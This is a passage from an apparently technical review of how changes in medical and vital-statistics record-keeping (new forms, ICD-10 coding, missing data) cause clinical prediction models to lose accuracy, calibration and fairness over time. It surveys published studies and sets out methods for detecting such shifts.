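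They used 21,877 stays from 2001 to 2012 to predict which patients would die in the unit, and 7.4% did. The inputs were basic demographics and 181 laboratory and vital-sign items from the first 24 hours. For each year from 2003 on, they trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

One version of each model used the raw item numbers, which changed with the software. Another used 68 groups that experts had put together by hand, so that the old and new heart rate items became one input. The table gives the average AUROC over the test years, and the largest drop from the first test year to any later one:

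| Model | Average, raw items | Average, grouped items | Largest drop, raw | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A random forest averages many decision trees, and the last two are neural networks for data that arrive over time.

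The random forest lost 0.29 with raw items but only 0.06 with grouped ones. Both versions used the same patients, years and outcomes. If older patients or better treatment had caused the loss, grouping the items should not have prevented most of it. Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to isolating a change in recording.

The comparison is imperfect because grouping connects old items to new ones and also merges duplicates, such as blood sugar from a finger stick and from a laboratory sample. Merging reduces the share of empty hourly values from over 90% to 78%, which can help a model even without a software change. On a random split, grouping raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.71 to 0.85, but it raised that of the random forest only from 0.82 to 0.86. Most of the difference between the random forest's two drops therefore probably comes from the new item numbers.

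Missingness indicators didn't solve the problem. Each item came with an indicator for whether anyone had measured it in that hour, plus the time since the last measurement. But the new items were missing from every training record before 2008, so the models could not learn how to use them. Most models recovered slowly once their training data included patients from the new system. Only GRU-D, which is designed for irregular measurements, began to recover after about two years of new data.

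The loss also depended on the outcome being predicted. In predicting a stay of more than three days, the random forest lost 0.10 with raw items and 0.03 with grouped ones. GRU-D lost 0.01 with raw items.

A random split would have hidden much of this drop in accuracy. With raw items, the random forest had a higher AUROC on a random split (0.82) than on later years (0.76 on average), because the random split put patients from both systems into the training data. With grouped items, the two figures were almost the same, 0.86 and 0.85. Nestor and colleagues report only AUROC, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

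### The month the diagnosis codes changed

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, used insurance claims from people with coronary artery disease to study the October 2015 switch to ICD-10 codes. They trained a neural network only on predictions of heart failure or stroke dated 2013 or earlier, then calculated its AUROC for each later month. The AUROC fell slowly at first, then rapidly between October and December 2015. They graph the results but don't give monthly figures, so the timing of the fall is clearer than its size.

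The fall happened even though the researchers had translated the old codes into new ones with the official conversion table and kept only the first three characters. But about 27% of the old codes have a complicated match and 3% have none. After the switch, some categories, including chronic ischaemic heart disease, appeared about twice as often or more. The number of people with a chronic disease can't double in a few weeks, so most of that increase must come from the change in coding.

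Lee and colleagues paired each patient who developed heart failure or stroke with one who didn't, matching them on age, sex, number of visits and prediction date. Half of the patients in every period therefore had the outcome, and changes in how common the disease was or in the patients' ages could not easily explain the fall.

The speed of the fall is still puzzling. The network used all of a patient's visits before the prediction date, about 18 on average, and in November 2015 most of those visits would still have had old codes. Outcomes were recorded in the new codes by then, but they came 90 to 360 days after the prediction, so the switch would already have affected outcomes for predictions made well before October. The network may have relied heavily on the latest visits, but the study doesn't test this.

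The models were also weak in absolute terms. Six types of network were trained on records from before the switch and tested on predictions from 2016 onwards. They were right about heart failure 53% to 54% of the time a year ahead and 62% to 64% of the time 90 days ahead, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Ten years of heart and stroke risk in England

The causes of slow changes are harder to identify. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) used general practice and hospital records from 1.1 million people in England to compare seven models, including a version of QRISK, that predict the five-year risk of heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease. They trained the models on patients with a start date in 2000 or earlier and tested them on patients from each year up to 2010, with 1999–2000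 as a reference.

Every model's AUROC fell as the gap grew, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. Calibration also worsened, most of all for heart failure. The recorded incidence of heart failure had changed a lot over the period, much more than that of the other two diseases.

To see whether the inputs had changed, Li and colleagues used the population stability index. It compares the share of patients in each category of an input in the training data, $p_i$, with the share in the later data, $q_i$:

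$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

For example, if the share of patients with no smoking status fell from 80% to 60%, the index for whether smoking status was recorded would be 0.20. Li and colleagues treated values below 0.1 as minor. Because nearly all inputs stayed below that level, Li and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the inputs and disease had changed (concept shift).

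The two exceptions were smoking status and systolic blood pressure. In April 2004, in the middle of the test period, the Quality and Outcomes Framework began paying practices to record both. Smoking status was missing for 70.9% of the patients in the study. More complete recording could therefore explain part of the decline, and it can look like concept shift in the recorded data. Measuring how large that part was would require completeness figures for each year.

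The most accurate model was a neural network called BEHRT, which uses a patient's whole history of diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. Its AUROC for heart failure was 0.954 in a same-period test, compared with 0.895 for QRISK. In later years it lost more accuracy than the statistical models but remained the most accurate. The larger loss could be because BEHRT had learned more about doctors' recording habits, as it can't distinguish a diagnosis that a doctor didn't record from a condition that the patient didn't have. Changes in treatment could also have affected BEHRT more because it has so many inputs.

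Li and colleagues excluded patients whose records ended within five years without the disease. For heart failure, this removed about two thirds of otherwise eligible patients. But they kept patients who developed heart failure and then left the practice. The measured incidence therefore depends partly on how many people leave their practices each year, and changes in that number could account for some of the apparent change in heart failure.

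### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven types of model on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. The models predicted whether a patient would develop a kidney injury in hospital, and the researchers tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

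*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that discrimination remained stable for all seven models, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but that all seven predicted too many kidney injuries. This overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

The most obvious cause of the overprediction is that kidney injuries became less common, falling from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. A model that was right on average in 2003 and kept the same average prediction would predict 24% too many injuries by the end, giving a calibration intercept of about −0.23. Davis and colleagues found that the growing overprediction was strongly linked to this fall. The types of model began to differ when the relationships between inputs and outcome changed.

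Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found the same pattern for deaths within 30 days of admission. A logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest, so the advantage isn't limited to machine learning.

The veterans also became older over those years, and more of them had a recorded history of cancer or diabetes. Some of the rise in diabetes may reflect better recording, as on the birth certificates. If so, a model that uses diabetes as a risk factor would predict more injuries even though the patients were no sicker. The study's results don't show how much of the rise came from better recording and how much from sicker patients.

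A heart surgery score gives a sense of what to look for. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Start of period (2001) | End of period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no clear trend. A fixed score depends only on its recorded inputs, so the rise in predicted risk must come from changes in those inputs, not from the fall in deaths. Patients were older on average, which is unlikely to be a recording effect, and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Surgeons may also have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients. Better recording of other risk factors would also raise predictions, so a researcher would need to check each input separately.

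More recent work on kidney injury still concentrates on discrimination. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026), a systematic review, includes an intensive care model whose AUROC stayed above 0.80 on both later patients and patients in other places. It also cites an earlier review that found studies of machine learning models for kidney injury seldom reported calibration.

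### Child deaths in Bangladesh

An apparent loss over time can also come from the choice of test patients. The Bangladesh study, *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, used household surveys from 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2022, covering 33,962 children and 1,290 deaths before age five. The researchers trained the same small neural network in several ways. Here "children screened per death" is how many of the 10% of children with the highest predicted risk a health worker would have to follow up for each death among them:

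| Test | AUROC | Children screened per death |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all four surveys | 0.775 | 5.6 |
| Train on 2011 and 2014, test on 2022 | 0.730 | 7.6 |
| Random split of the 2022 survey | 0.669 | 11.0 |

The AUROCs of the two versions differed by only 0.006 (95% interval −0.012 to 0.022) for the 2,387 children from 2022 who were in the test sets for both the first and second rows. The version trained on some 2022 records did no better, within the margin of error, than the one trained only on records up to 2014. The drop of 0.045 between the two rows is therefore not good evidence that the model lost accuracy because it had to predict a later survey.

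The children in 2022 were harder to rank by risk. Random splits of the 2011 and 2014 surveys alone gave AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.753, compared with 0.669 for 2022. The researchers suggest that as poverty-related deaths become rarer, a larger share of the remaining deaths come from causes that a household survey doesn't measure.

The screening workload also depends on how common deaths are. In the random split, 3.8% of the test children died, compared with 3.1% in 2022. That difference alone would raise the number of children screened per death from 5.6 to about 6.9, which is more than half of the increase to 7.6.

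The study included a small check on missing data, using a separate XGBoost model with 20 inputs. Filling gaps with the median, the most common value or zero gave the same AUROC of 0.686, and adding missingness indicators made no difference. The check only compared ways of filling existing gaps, so it can't show what would happen if many more answers went missing. The results may have been identical because there were few gaps, or because the median and the most common answer were usually zero.

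A model trained without any of the four items on access to healthcare, such as delivery in a clinic, did just as well as the full model, with an AUROC of 0.737 compared with 0.730. If a later survey dropped these items, however, a model trained with them could still go wrong, because it would apply the weights it had learned for them to the same filled-in value for every child.

### What a test of missingness alone would need

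These studies hold different things fixed, and that determines how far they can trace a loss to the records:

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What else could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| US births, 2013 and 2014 | Data processing and, nearly, the death rate | Too few deaths in the states that changed forms |
| Raw and grouped items, Boston | Patients, years and outcomes | Grouping also merges duplicate items |
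| Before and after October 2015, US claims | Age, sex and share with the outcome | Codes changed in meaning as well as completeness |
| English patients, 2000 to 2010 | Data source and list of inputs | Treatment, incidence and loss to follow-up |
| Veterans, 2003 to 2012 | Hospital system and outcome | Fewer injuries and older patients |
| Old and newer training data, Bangladesh | The children in the test | Size of the training sample |

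To attribute a loss of accuracy to missing data alone, a researcher has to score the same patients under both ways of recording. A researcher could do this with the 2014 birth records from the six states that had just adopted the new form. They would run the old model on the records as they are, then run it again after hiding the mothers' education, month of first prenatal visit and smoking status and filling the gaps with the 2013 medians. Because the babies and their outcomes are the same in both runs, any difference in accuracy would come from the missing values.

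Hiding values would imitate the real gaps almost exactly here, because the national file left out these items for every mother who lived in a state that still used the old form. The researcher would therefore hide them for everyone. In other data, hiding values often imitates real gaps poorly, because nobody knows which patients would have left an answer blank.

A second comparison would measure the effect of the new form as a whole. Let $a$ be the model's calibration intercept in a group of states in a given year. The effect of the switch is then

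$$(a_{\text{switched},\,2014} - a_{\text{switched},\,2013}) - (a_{\text{others},\,2014} - a_{\text{others},\,2013})$$

If the intercept fell by 0.10 in the states that switched and by 0.02 in those that had used the new form for years, the difference would be −0.08. That would mean the switch made predictions about 8% too high. Subtracting the change in the other states removes the effect of nationwide changes, such as better treatment, if both groups would have changed in the same way without the switch.

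The two results may differ because a new form changes answers as well as filling gaps. For instance, the recorded start of prenatal care typically moves later when a state switches forms. Van Calster and colleagues point out that better measurements can still make an existing model's predictions worse. The first comparison would capture only the effect of missing values, while the second would also capture the effect of changed answers.

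Both need far more births than Foo and Chang's test sample. The six states had about 240,000 births in 2014 and, at the national rate, about 1,400 infant deaths. That is enough to detect a change in calibration of roughly 8% between the two years, but not an effect as small as the one in the smoking calculation. The researcher would also need access to a restricted version of the file, because the public version omits the mother's state of residence.

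## Which patients lose accuracy

The six states that adopted the new birth certificate in 2014 had only about 6% of US births, but the switch changed the records of nearly all mothers who lived there. Recording changes often apply to particular states, hospitals, laboratories or versions of a form, so an item can disappear completely from some patients' records while remaining in everyone else's.

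Take the earlier smoking example, in which the training-year form records half of the 2,000 smokers among 10,000 patients. Suppose the patients come from ten similar hospitals of equal size, and the number of recorded smokers later falls from 1,000 to 900. Either every hospital misses a few more smokers, or one hospital drops the smoking question:

| | Every hospital misses a few more | One hospital drops the question |
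|---|---|---|
| Recorded smokers | 900 | 900 |
| Predicted readmissions | 353 | 353 |
| Actual readmissions | 360 | 360 |
| Largest error at any hospital | 2% too low | 20% too low |

The overall figures are identical because, in both cases, 100 smokers who used to get a correct prediction of 10% now get 2.9%. But if one hospital dropped the smoking question, all 100 are its patients, and its total is badly wrong.

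Social circumstances also affect which data are missing, as with the fathers' ages missing from teenage mothers' birth certificates. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways some groups end up with more gaps in their medical records. People with poor access to care get fewer tests. Guidelines written with one group in mind can miss another. For example, women with heart failure more often report fatigue, while men more often report chest pain, so a rule based on chest pain sends fewer women for a heart scan. Doctors also tend to record what they expect to be abnormal, such as the weight of a patient who looks underweight.

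A change in any of these habits would alter some groups' records more than others'. For example, if a new guideline listed fatigue as a warning sign of heart disease, more heart scans would appear, mainly in women's records.

### How an average hides a badly predicted group

Suppose a recording change affects 10% of patients. The model predicts a risk of 8% for them when their real risk is 3.6%, and it is right about everyone else, whose average risk is also 3.6%. For 10,000 patients, this gives:

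| | Patients | Predicted outcomes | Actual outcomes | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 1,000 | 80 | 36 | 0.45 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 324 | 324 | 1.00 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 404 | 360 | 0.89 |

The model predicts more than twice as many outcomes as occur in the affected group, but the overall ratio is 0.89, which looks like a mild problem. In general, if a group has a share $g$ of all outcomes and the model's predictions for it are $k$ times too high, the overall ratio is

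$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{1}{1+g(k-1)}$$

If the group were 1% of patients instead of 10%, the ratio would be 0.99, and nobody would investigate.

Lowering every prediction by 11% would correct the total when the ratio is 0.89, but the affected group's predictions would still be about twice as high as they should be. Predictions for the other 9,000 patients, which had been right, would become 11% too low.

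Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If another 1,000 patients had a real risk of 8% and a predicted risk of 3.6%, the overall ratio would be exactly 1.

### Shifts that affect only some patients

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) examined how often changes affect only part of a population. It covered 242 outcomes (new diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results) among members of a private insurer, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Each of the 1,010 prediction tasks was one outcome in one year between 2015 and 2020.

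For each task, they trained one logistic regression on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on the current year's data. They counted a shift if the newer model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. In the whole population, 9.7% of tasks had shifted, but 93.0% had shifted in at least one subgroup.

The 93.0% probably overestimates real change. The researchers found each subgroup by training a decision tree to pick out patients for whom the older model did worse, and the tree could use the outcome. A subgroup might be "people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer", which no doctor could identify in advance. Also, two models trained on different samples from the same year would disagree about some patients, so picking out those for whom one model did worse would suggest a shift even if nothing had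 changed. Testing on separate patients, as the researchers did, doesn't remove this problem, because the two models disagree about the same kinds of patients in any sample.

Some of the shifts clearly came from changes in how results were recorded. Before 2020, 32 of the 36 tasks that had shifted in the whole population involved laboratory results. One involved the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories switched to a newer formula for calculating it, and their results began to appear under a different code. A model trained in 2017 to predict low results under the new code had data only from the few laboratories that switched early, and it missed many of the low results in 2018. When Ji and colleagues merged all six versions of the measure into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on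 2018 data.

Differences in recording between hospitals can cause a similar loss of accuracy. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly treats poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. By a rough calculation, that subgroup could account for the whole average decline.

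Their method identified one input, the number of earlier emergency visits, that the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the change in the mix of inputs no longer caused a statistically significant loss in any subgroup. The hospitals also treated different patients, but correcting one input could not have changed that, so the difference in extraction must have contributed to the loss.

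### Fairness drift among surgical patients

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) uses the term *fairness drift* for a model's performance changing by different amounts in different groups. For example, a model that was equally accurate for men and women when a hospital adopted it might later be more accurate for one group than the other.

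The largest test of this so far is probably *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The researchers trained random forests on cases from 2013, without race as an input, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men.

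The groups already differed in 2013. In the table, *accuracy* is the share of patients whom the model put on the right side of its risk threshold, and *sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome whom it flagged. The differences are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Difference in 2013 | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black minus white | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.1) | −0.5 (−1.9 to 0.8) | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) |
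| Accuracy, women minus men | 12.5 (11.2 to 13.7) | 9.6 (8.0 to 11.3) | 9.0 (7.8 to 10.2) |
| Sensitivity, women minus men | 8.6 (−22.5 to 21.5) | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) |

The models were more accurate for women than for men, but they missed a larger share of the women who went on to have pneumonia or a readmission. The models put more women below the threshold. This was correct for most of them because these outcomes were rarer in women, but it missed the few who did have one.

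Over the next ten years, some gaps widened and others narrowed. The researchers also kept a second version of each model, which they adjusted whenever its calibration for the whole population worsened. They adjusted the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The paper shows the size of the later gaps in graphs, but its text gives the direction:

| Gap | Without updating | With updating |
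|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned to about its original size |
| Death, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened more slowly |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened just as much |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and was wider than without updating in later years |

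In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. Accuracy had started 1.3 points higher for Black patients, so that lead presumably disappeared before a gap opened in the other direction. In the other two models, the accuracy gaps by race showed no clear drift.

The last row of the table shows why a narrower gap between groups can be a misleading goal. Without updating, the calibration gap between men and women narrowed because predictions got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Updating left a wider gap because it helped men more, though it did no obvious harm to women. It probably helped men more because there were ten times as many operations on men as on women, so an adjustment that fits the whole population mostly fits men.

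Retraining a model for everyone can also harm a subgroup. Singh and colleagues took a model that predicts whether people in Nebraska have public health insurance and retrained it for Louisiana. Retraining raised the overall AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73, but the retrained model's AUROC in one subgroup was only 0.42, which is worse than guessing. When they instead changed the model only for the people most affected by the move, the AUROC was 0.66 in that subgroup and 0.75 overall. However, they chose the subgroup because the retrained model did badly there, which biases the comparison against retraining, and the intervals for the two subgroup AUROCs overlap.

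The veterans' study doesn't separate changes in recording from changes in patients or surgery. Recorded hypertension with complications rose from 5.9% of cases in 2013 to 10.5% in later years, and US hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes in 2015. Some of that rise may come from coding, but the patients' health and age also changed. Nobody has measured how much each contributed to the gaps.

### Two ways to fill the same gap

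How a developer fills in missing values can also determine which group gets worse predictions. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that replacing a missing value with the average for the patient's own group, such as women, can make the filled-in values worse for the group it is supposed to help. This approach is common because it seems fairer than using the average for everyone.

If a program fills every gap in a group with the same value $v$, the average squared error of the filled-in values is

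$$(v-\mu_{\text{missing}})^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{missing}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{missing}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{missing}}$ are the average and variance of the values that nobody recorded. Suppose the recorded results of a blood test average 100 for all patients and 120 for one group. If doctors tested that group's patients mainly when they looked ill, the untested ones might really average 95. Filling their gaps with 120 is then off by 25 on average, while filling them with 100 is off by only 5. If the untested patients average 118 instead, the group average is much better. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so they can't tell the developer which method to choose.

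The researchers then used laboratory results from the first 24 hours to predict death within the following week for 36,296 patients in the intensive care data from Beth Israel Deaconess. Filling gaps with the overall average gave an AUROC of 0.745, and using separate averages for Black and non-Black patients gave 0.744. But if the hospital gave priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, the model would miss a larger share of the deaths among Black patients than among others with separate averages, and a smaller share with the overall average. Only a tenth of the patients were in the test set, so the number of deaths among Black patients was probably small and the reversal could partly be chance.

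Missingness indicators raised the overall AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.79, but their effect on the gaps depended on which groups were compared. Of the methods compared, multiple imputation with indicators and group membership gave the smallest AUROC gap by ethnicity and the largest by type of insurance. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (Teeple, 2023) compared methods for handling missing laboratory results in a model that helps decide who gets palliative care. No method removed the gap between Black and white patients. Indicators produced the largest gap, which would have directed more palliative care to white patients, though this result comes from a single site.

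Some developers fill in a normal result when a test is missing, assuming the doctor saw no reason to order it. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, a study of lactate tests in patients with sepsis, warns that this probably introduces bias. If doctors test one group less often, they miss more of its abnormal values, and the program records those patients as normal.

### Whether more complete records narrow the gaps

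In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* (*JAMIA Open*, 2023), Teeple, Smith and colleagues tested whether filling in missing data reduces racial differences in predictive accuracy. They used 61,782 visits to the emergency department at Johns Hopkins Hospital in 2016 and 2017, and a model that helps nurses decide how urgently each patient needs care.

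One of the model's inputs is the problem list, the part of the electronic record where doctors enter a patient's conditions, and its gaps are unflagged. The researchers trained the model on the lists as they stood when patients arrived. They then tested it twice on the same visits, once with the arrival list and once with the list as it stood at the end of the visit. These are the results for predicting admission to hospital:

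| | Black, arrival list | Black, final list | White, arrival list | White, final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.773 | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.799 |
| Average calibration error (points) | 1.9 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| False positive rate | 19.9% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 31.6% |
| False negative rate | 41.7% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |

At this hospital, the fuller lists raised the AUROC by almost the same amount for Black and white patients. The gap in calibration error between the two groups narrowed from 5.2 to 2.8 points, but the gap in false positives, which were more common among white patients, widened from 6.6 to 9.0 points. The gap in false negatives (missed admissions), which were more common among Black patients, also seemed to widen, from 3.1 to 4.7 points, though that change could be due to chance. Which group gets the less accurate predictions therefore depends on which error matters most.

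Records also improved less for Black patients than for white patients. On arrival, the problem list was empty in about 36% of visits for both groups. By the end of the visit, this had fallen to 20% for white patients and 24% for Black patients. Black patients were more likely to go home from the emergency department or to leave before anyone saw them, which gave doctors less chance to add to their lists.

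The test probably also exaggerates the benefit of complete lists. Patients who are admitted spend longer with doctors, who can add more diagnoses, so a long final list is partly a sign that the admission has already happened. Teeple and colleagues repeated the analysis without updating two conditions that often begin in hospital, sepsis and acute kidney injury, and the results hardly changed. But a longer stay still gives doctors more time to record every other condition. They conclude that missing problem-list entries are unlikely to be causing large racial differences in this model's performance.

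When one clinic starts keeping more complete records, a model can become less well calibrated there than at another clinic, even if it was equally well calibrated at both before. In the smoking example, suppose two clinics each record half of their smokers, and then one starts recording all of them. Its predictions for non-smokers again become 44% too high, while the other clinic's predictions stay accurate.

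A model adapted to sparse records can also do worse on complete ones. The intensive care study *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) includes models retrained on records with half or three quarters of the observations removed. On complete records, their log loss, a penalty for wrong probabilities, was higher by 0.004 and 0.018 respectively. For comparison, adding information about observation patterns to the study's locally trained models lowered log loss by 0.004. If a hospital adapted its model to sparse records and then improved its record-keeping, predictions for its patients could become less accurate until someone changed the model again.

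### Groups too small to judge

Checking a model's accuracy in a subgroup works only if the group has enough outcomes. If a model predicts $D$ deaths in a group and is right on average, the 95% range for the actual number extends roughly $196/\sqrt{D}$ percent in either direction by chance. With 100 expected deaths, that is about 20%. Detecting an error of 10% takes nearly 400 deaths, or about 70,000 births at the 2024 US infant death rate.

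In the earlier example with 1,000 affected patients, the model predicted 80 outcomes and 36 occurred, which chance can't explain. If the group had only 100 patients, the model would predict 8 outcomes and about 4 would occur. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, a shortfall that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The veterans' study was large, but its 2013 test set probably included fewer than 30 deaths among women. The difference in AUROC between women and men for predicting death was 0.023 (95% interval −0.218 to 0.122). The researchers observed no difference by sex, but the data couldn't rule out a very large one. Each later quarter also had few deaths among women, so a sudden change in accuracy would be hard to tell from noise.

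Researchers sometimes treat a statistically non-significant difference between groups as evidence of fairness. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that warns of critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model detected 83% of these events in white patients (95% interval 72% to 93%) and 57% in Black patients (33% to 81%). The difference had a p-value of 0.07, and the paper reports that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". The width of the interval for Black patients suggests that they had only about 16 events. A study would need roughly 45 events in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 26 percentage points.

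Studies often leave the smallest groups out of the analysis. The P-WIN researchers excluded groups with fewer than 10 events. *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, a study of people with type 2 diabetes, excluded Asian patients and other smaller ethnic groups from its fairness comparison because they made up only 6% of the cohort and their results might vary too much.

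Race and ethnicity can also be missing. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* found that children with no recorded race or ethnicity differed significantly from the others, so a check that drops them leaves out children unlike those it keeps. Patients with no recorded race may also have the least complete data on other inputs. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, which examines a model of emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays, most inputs were missing for under 5% of patients overall. Among patients of unknown race, 17% of the data were missing, and many of these patients had conditions that made it hard to answer questions.

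## Detecting a change in recording and a loss of accuracy

An agency usually documents a new form before or alongside the first records that use it. Patients' outcomes arrive last, and for infant deaths they can take more than a year. Checking documents and records can therefore detect a change in recording sooner than checking outcomes, but only outcomes can show that a model has become less accurate.

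### Comparing the documentation

An analyst can start by comparing the two years' documentation for each of the model's inputs, checking which form versions include the item, which codes it can take, which columns it occupies and which states its reporting flag excludes. For the 2013 and 2014 birth files, this would show that Michigan's smoking answers were newly included, the length of pregnancy was measured in a new way and birth weight had moved to a new position.

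A program can detect some changes in recording by listing every code that appears in one year's records but not in the other's, including codes that nobody documented. It misses codes that exist in both years but changed meaning, as "other and unknown Hispanic" did in 2023.

Documentation also leaves out unannounced changes, such as new habits at a hospital or a software fault, so the analyst has to look at the records too.

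### Counting missing values

The simplest check on the records is to compare the share of missing values for each item. Suppose each year's file has a million records, and the share with no smoking answer rises from 2.0% to 2.1%. The standard two-proportion test divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.021-0.020}{\sqrt{0.0205 \times 0.9795 \times \left(\frac{1}{10^6}+\frac{1}{10^6}\right)}} = \frac{0.001}{0.0002} = 5.0$$

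Any value beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one as extreme as 5.0 less than once in a million comparisons. In files this large, a difference of 0.04 percentage points is significant. Almost any two years will differ by that much, so the analyst learns very little from a significant result.

It is more useful to ask how far the predictions move. The change in the average prediction is

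$$\Delta \bar p = \Delta m \times d$$

where $\Delta m$ is the extra share of records that lack the item, and $d$ is the average change in a patient's predicted risk when the item disappears. An analyst can estimate $d$ by deleting the item from complete records and running the model again.

In the smoking example, suppose a fifth of the patients smoke, the program fills blanks with "no", and this lowers a smoker's predicted risk from 10% to 2.9%. Then $d$ is about −1.4 points, and the 1,000 extra blanks lower the predicted total by 14 readmissions, in a file with about 36,000.

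For birth weight, by contrast, $d$ is about 29 points in the earlier example of a software fault that deletes one weight in a hundred, so predicted deaths rise by roughly 40%. The population stability index, which Li and colleagues used on English patients, would be only 0.025, far below their limit of 0.1 for a minor change. No single limit on missing rates can work for every item, because $d$ varies too much between items.

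Analysts should also calculate missing rates for each site and patient group. In small groups, even a large change may not be statistically significant. If a clinic with 50 patients a year goes from 2 blanks to 6, its missing rate triples, but $z$ is only 1.5. Testing many groups also produces false positives. Checking 50 items in 50 states for 4 groups of mothers takes 10,000 tests, and about 500 would be significant at the 5% level even if nothing had changed. Ranking the results by their effect on predictions leaves a much shorter list to investigate.

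Rates for single items can also stay the same while the combinations change. In this example, each of two items is missing for 10% of patients in both years:

| | Both recorded | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Later year | 90% | 0% | 10% |

More patients have complete records in the later year, but ten times as many as before lack both items. If the model uses one item to make up for the other, it can't do so for these patients. Items that start to go missing together also suggest a common cause, such as a page being removed from a form. A table of the most common combinations of missing items in each year is enough to find such changes, and any combination that never occurred in the training year is worth investigating.

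### When poor recording looks like a real fall

None of these counts detects unflagged missingness, because every field has an answer. Recorded smoking is the share of mothers who smoke multiplied by the share of smokers whom the form records. If it falls from 9% to 5%, either of those shares could have changed:

| | Mothers who smoke | Smokers whom the form records | Recorded smokers | Smokers among the "no" answers |
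|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1.1% |
| Later year, worse recording | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5.3% |
| Later year, less smoking | 5.6% | 90% | 5% | 0.6% |

The certificate data on smoking are identical in the last two rows, so more certificates would not help tell them apart. The analyst needs a source that doesn't depend on the certificate's smoking question. For births, one option is the Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System, a CDC survey that asks a sample of new mothers about smoking. If the survey rate holds steady while the certificate rate falls, worse recording is the likely cause. For vaccination, the analyst could use a regional immunisation registry. For diabetes, insulin prescriptions or blood sugar results in the same patient's record may be enough.

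A hospital can also audit its own records by checking 400 randomly chosen "no" answers against the full medical notes. Staff should find about 21 smokers if recording got worse and about 2 if smoking really fell, assuming the notes are more complete than the form.

The timing of a drop is weaker evidence of its cause. A real fall in smoking usually takes years and affects more than one state, so a sudden drop in the month when one state changes its form is probably due to the change in recording.

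### Comparing whole years at once

A model with hundreds of inputs has too many items and combinations to check by hand. The analyst can instead train a classifier to tell the two years apart. The analyst mixes records from both years, removes dates and record numbers, trains the classifier on half of the records to predict each one's year, and tests it on the other half. If the years are indistinguishable, the classifier's AUROC will be about 0.5. If the AUROC is higher, the inputs the classifier relies on most are the ones to examine. The classifier can also supply weights for correcting a model.

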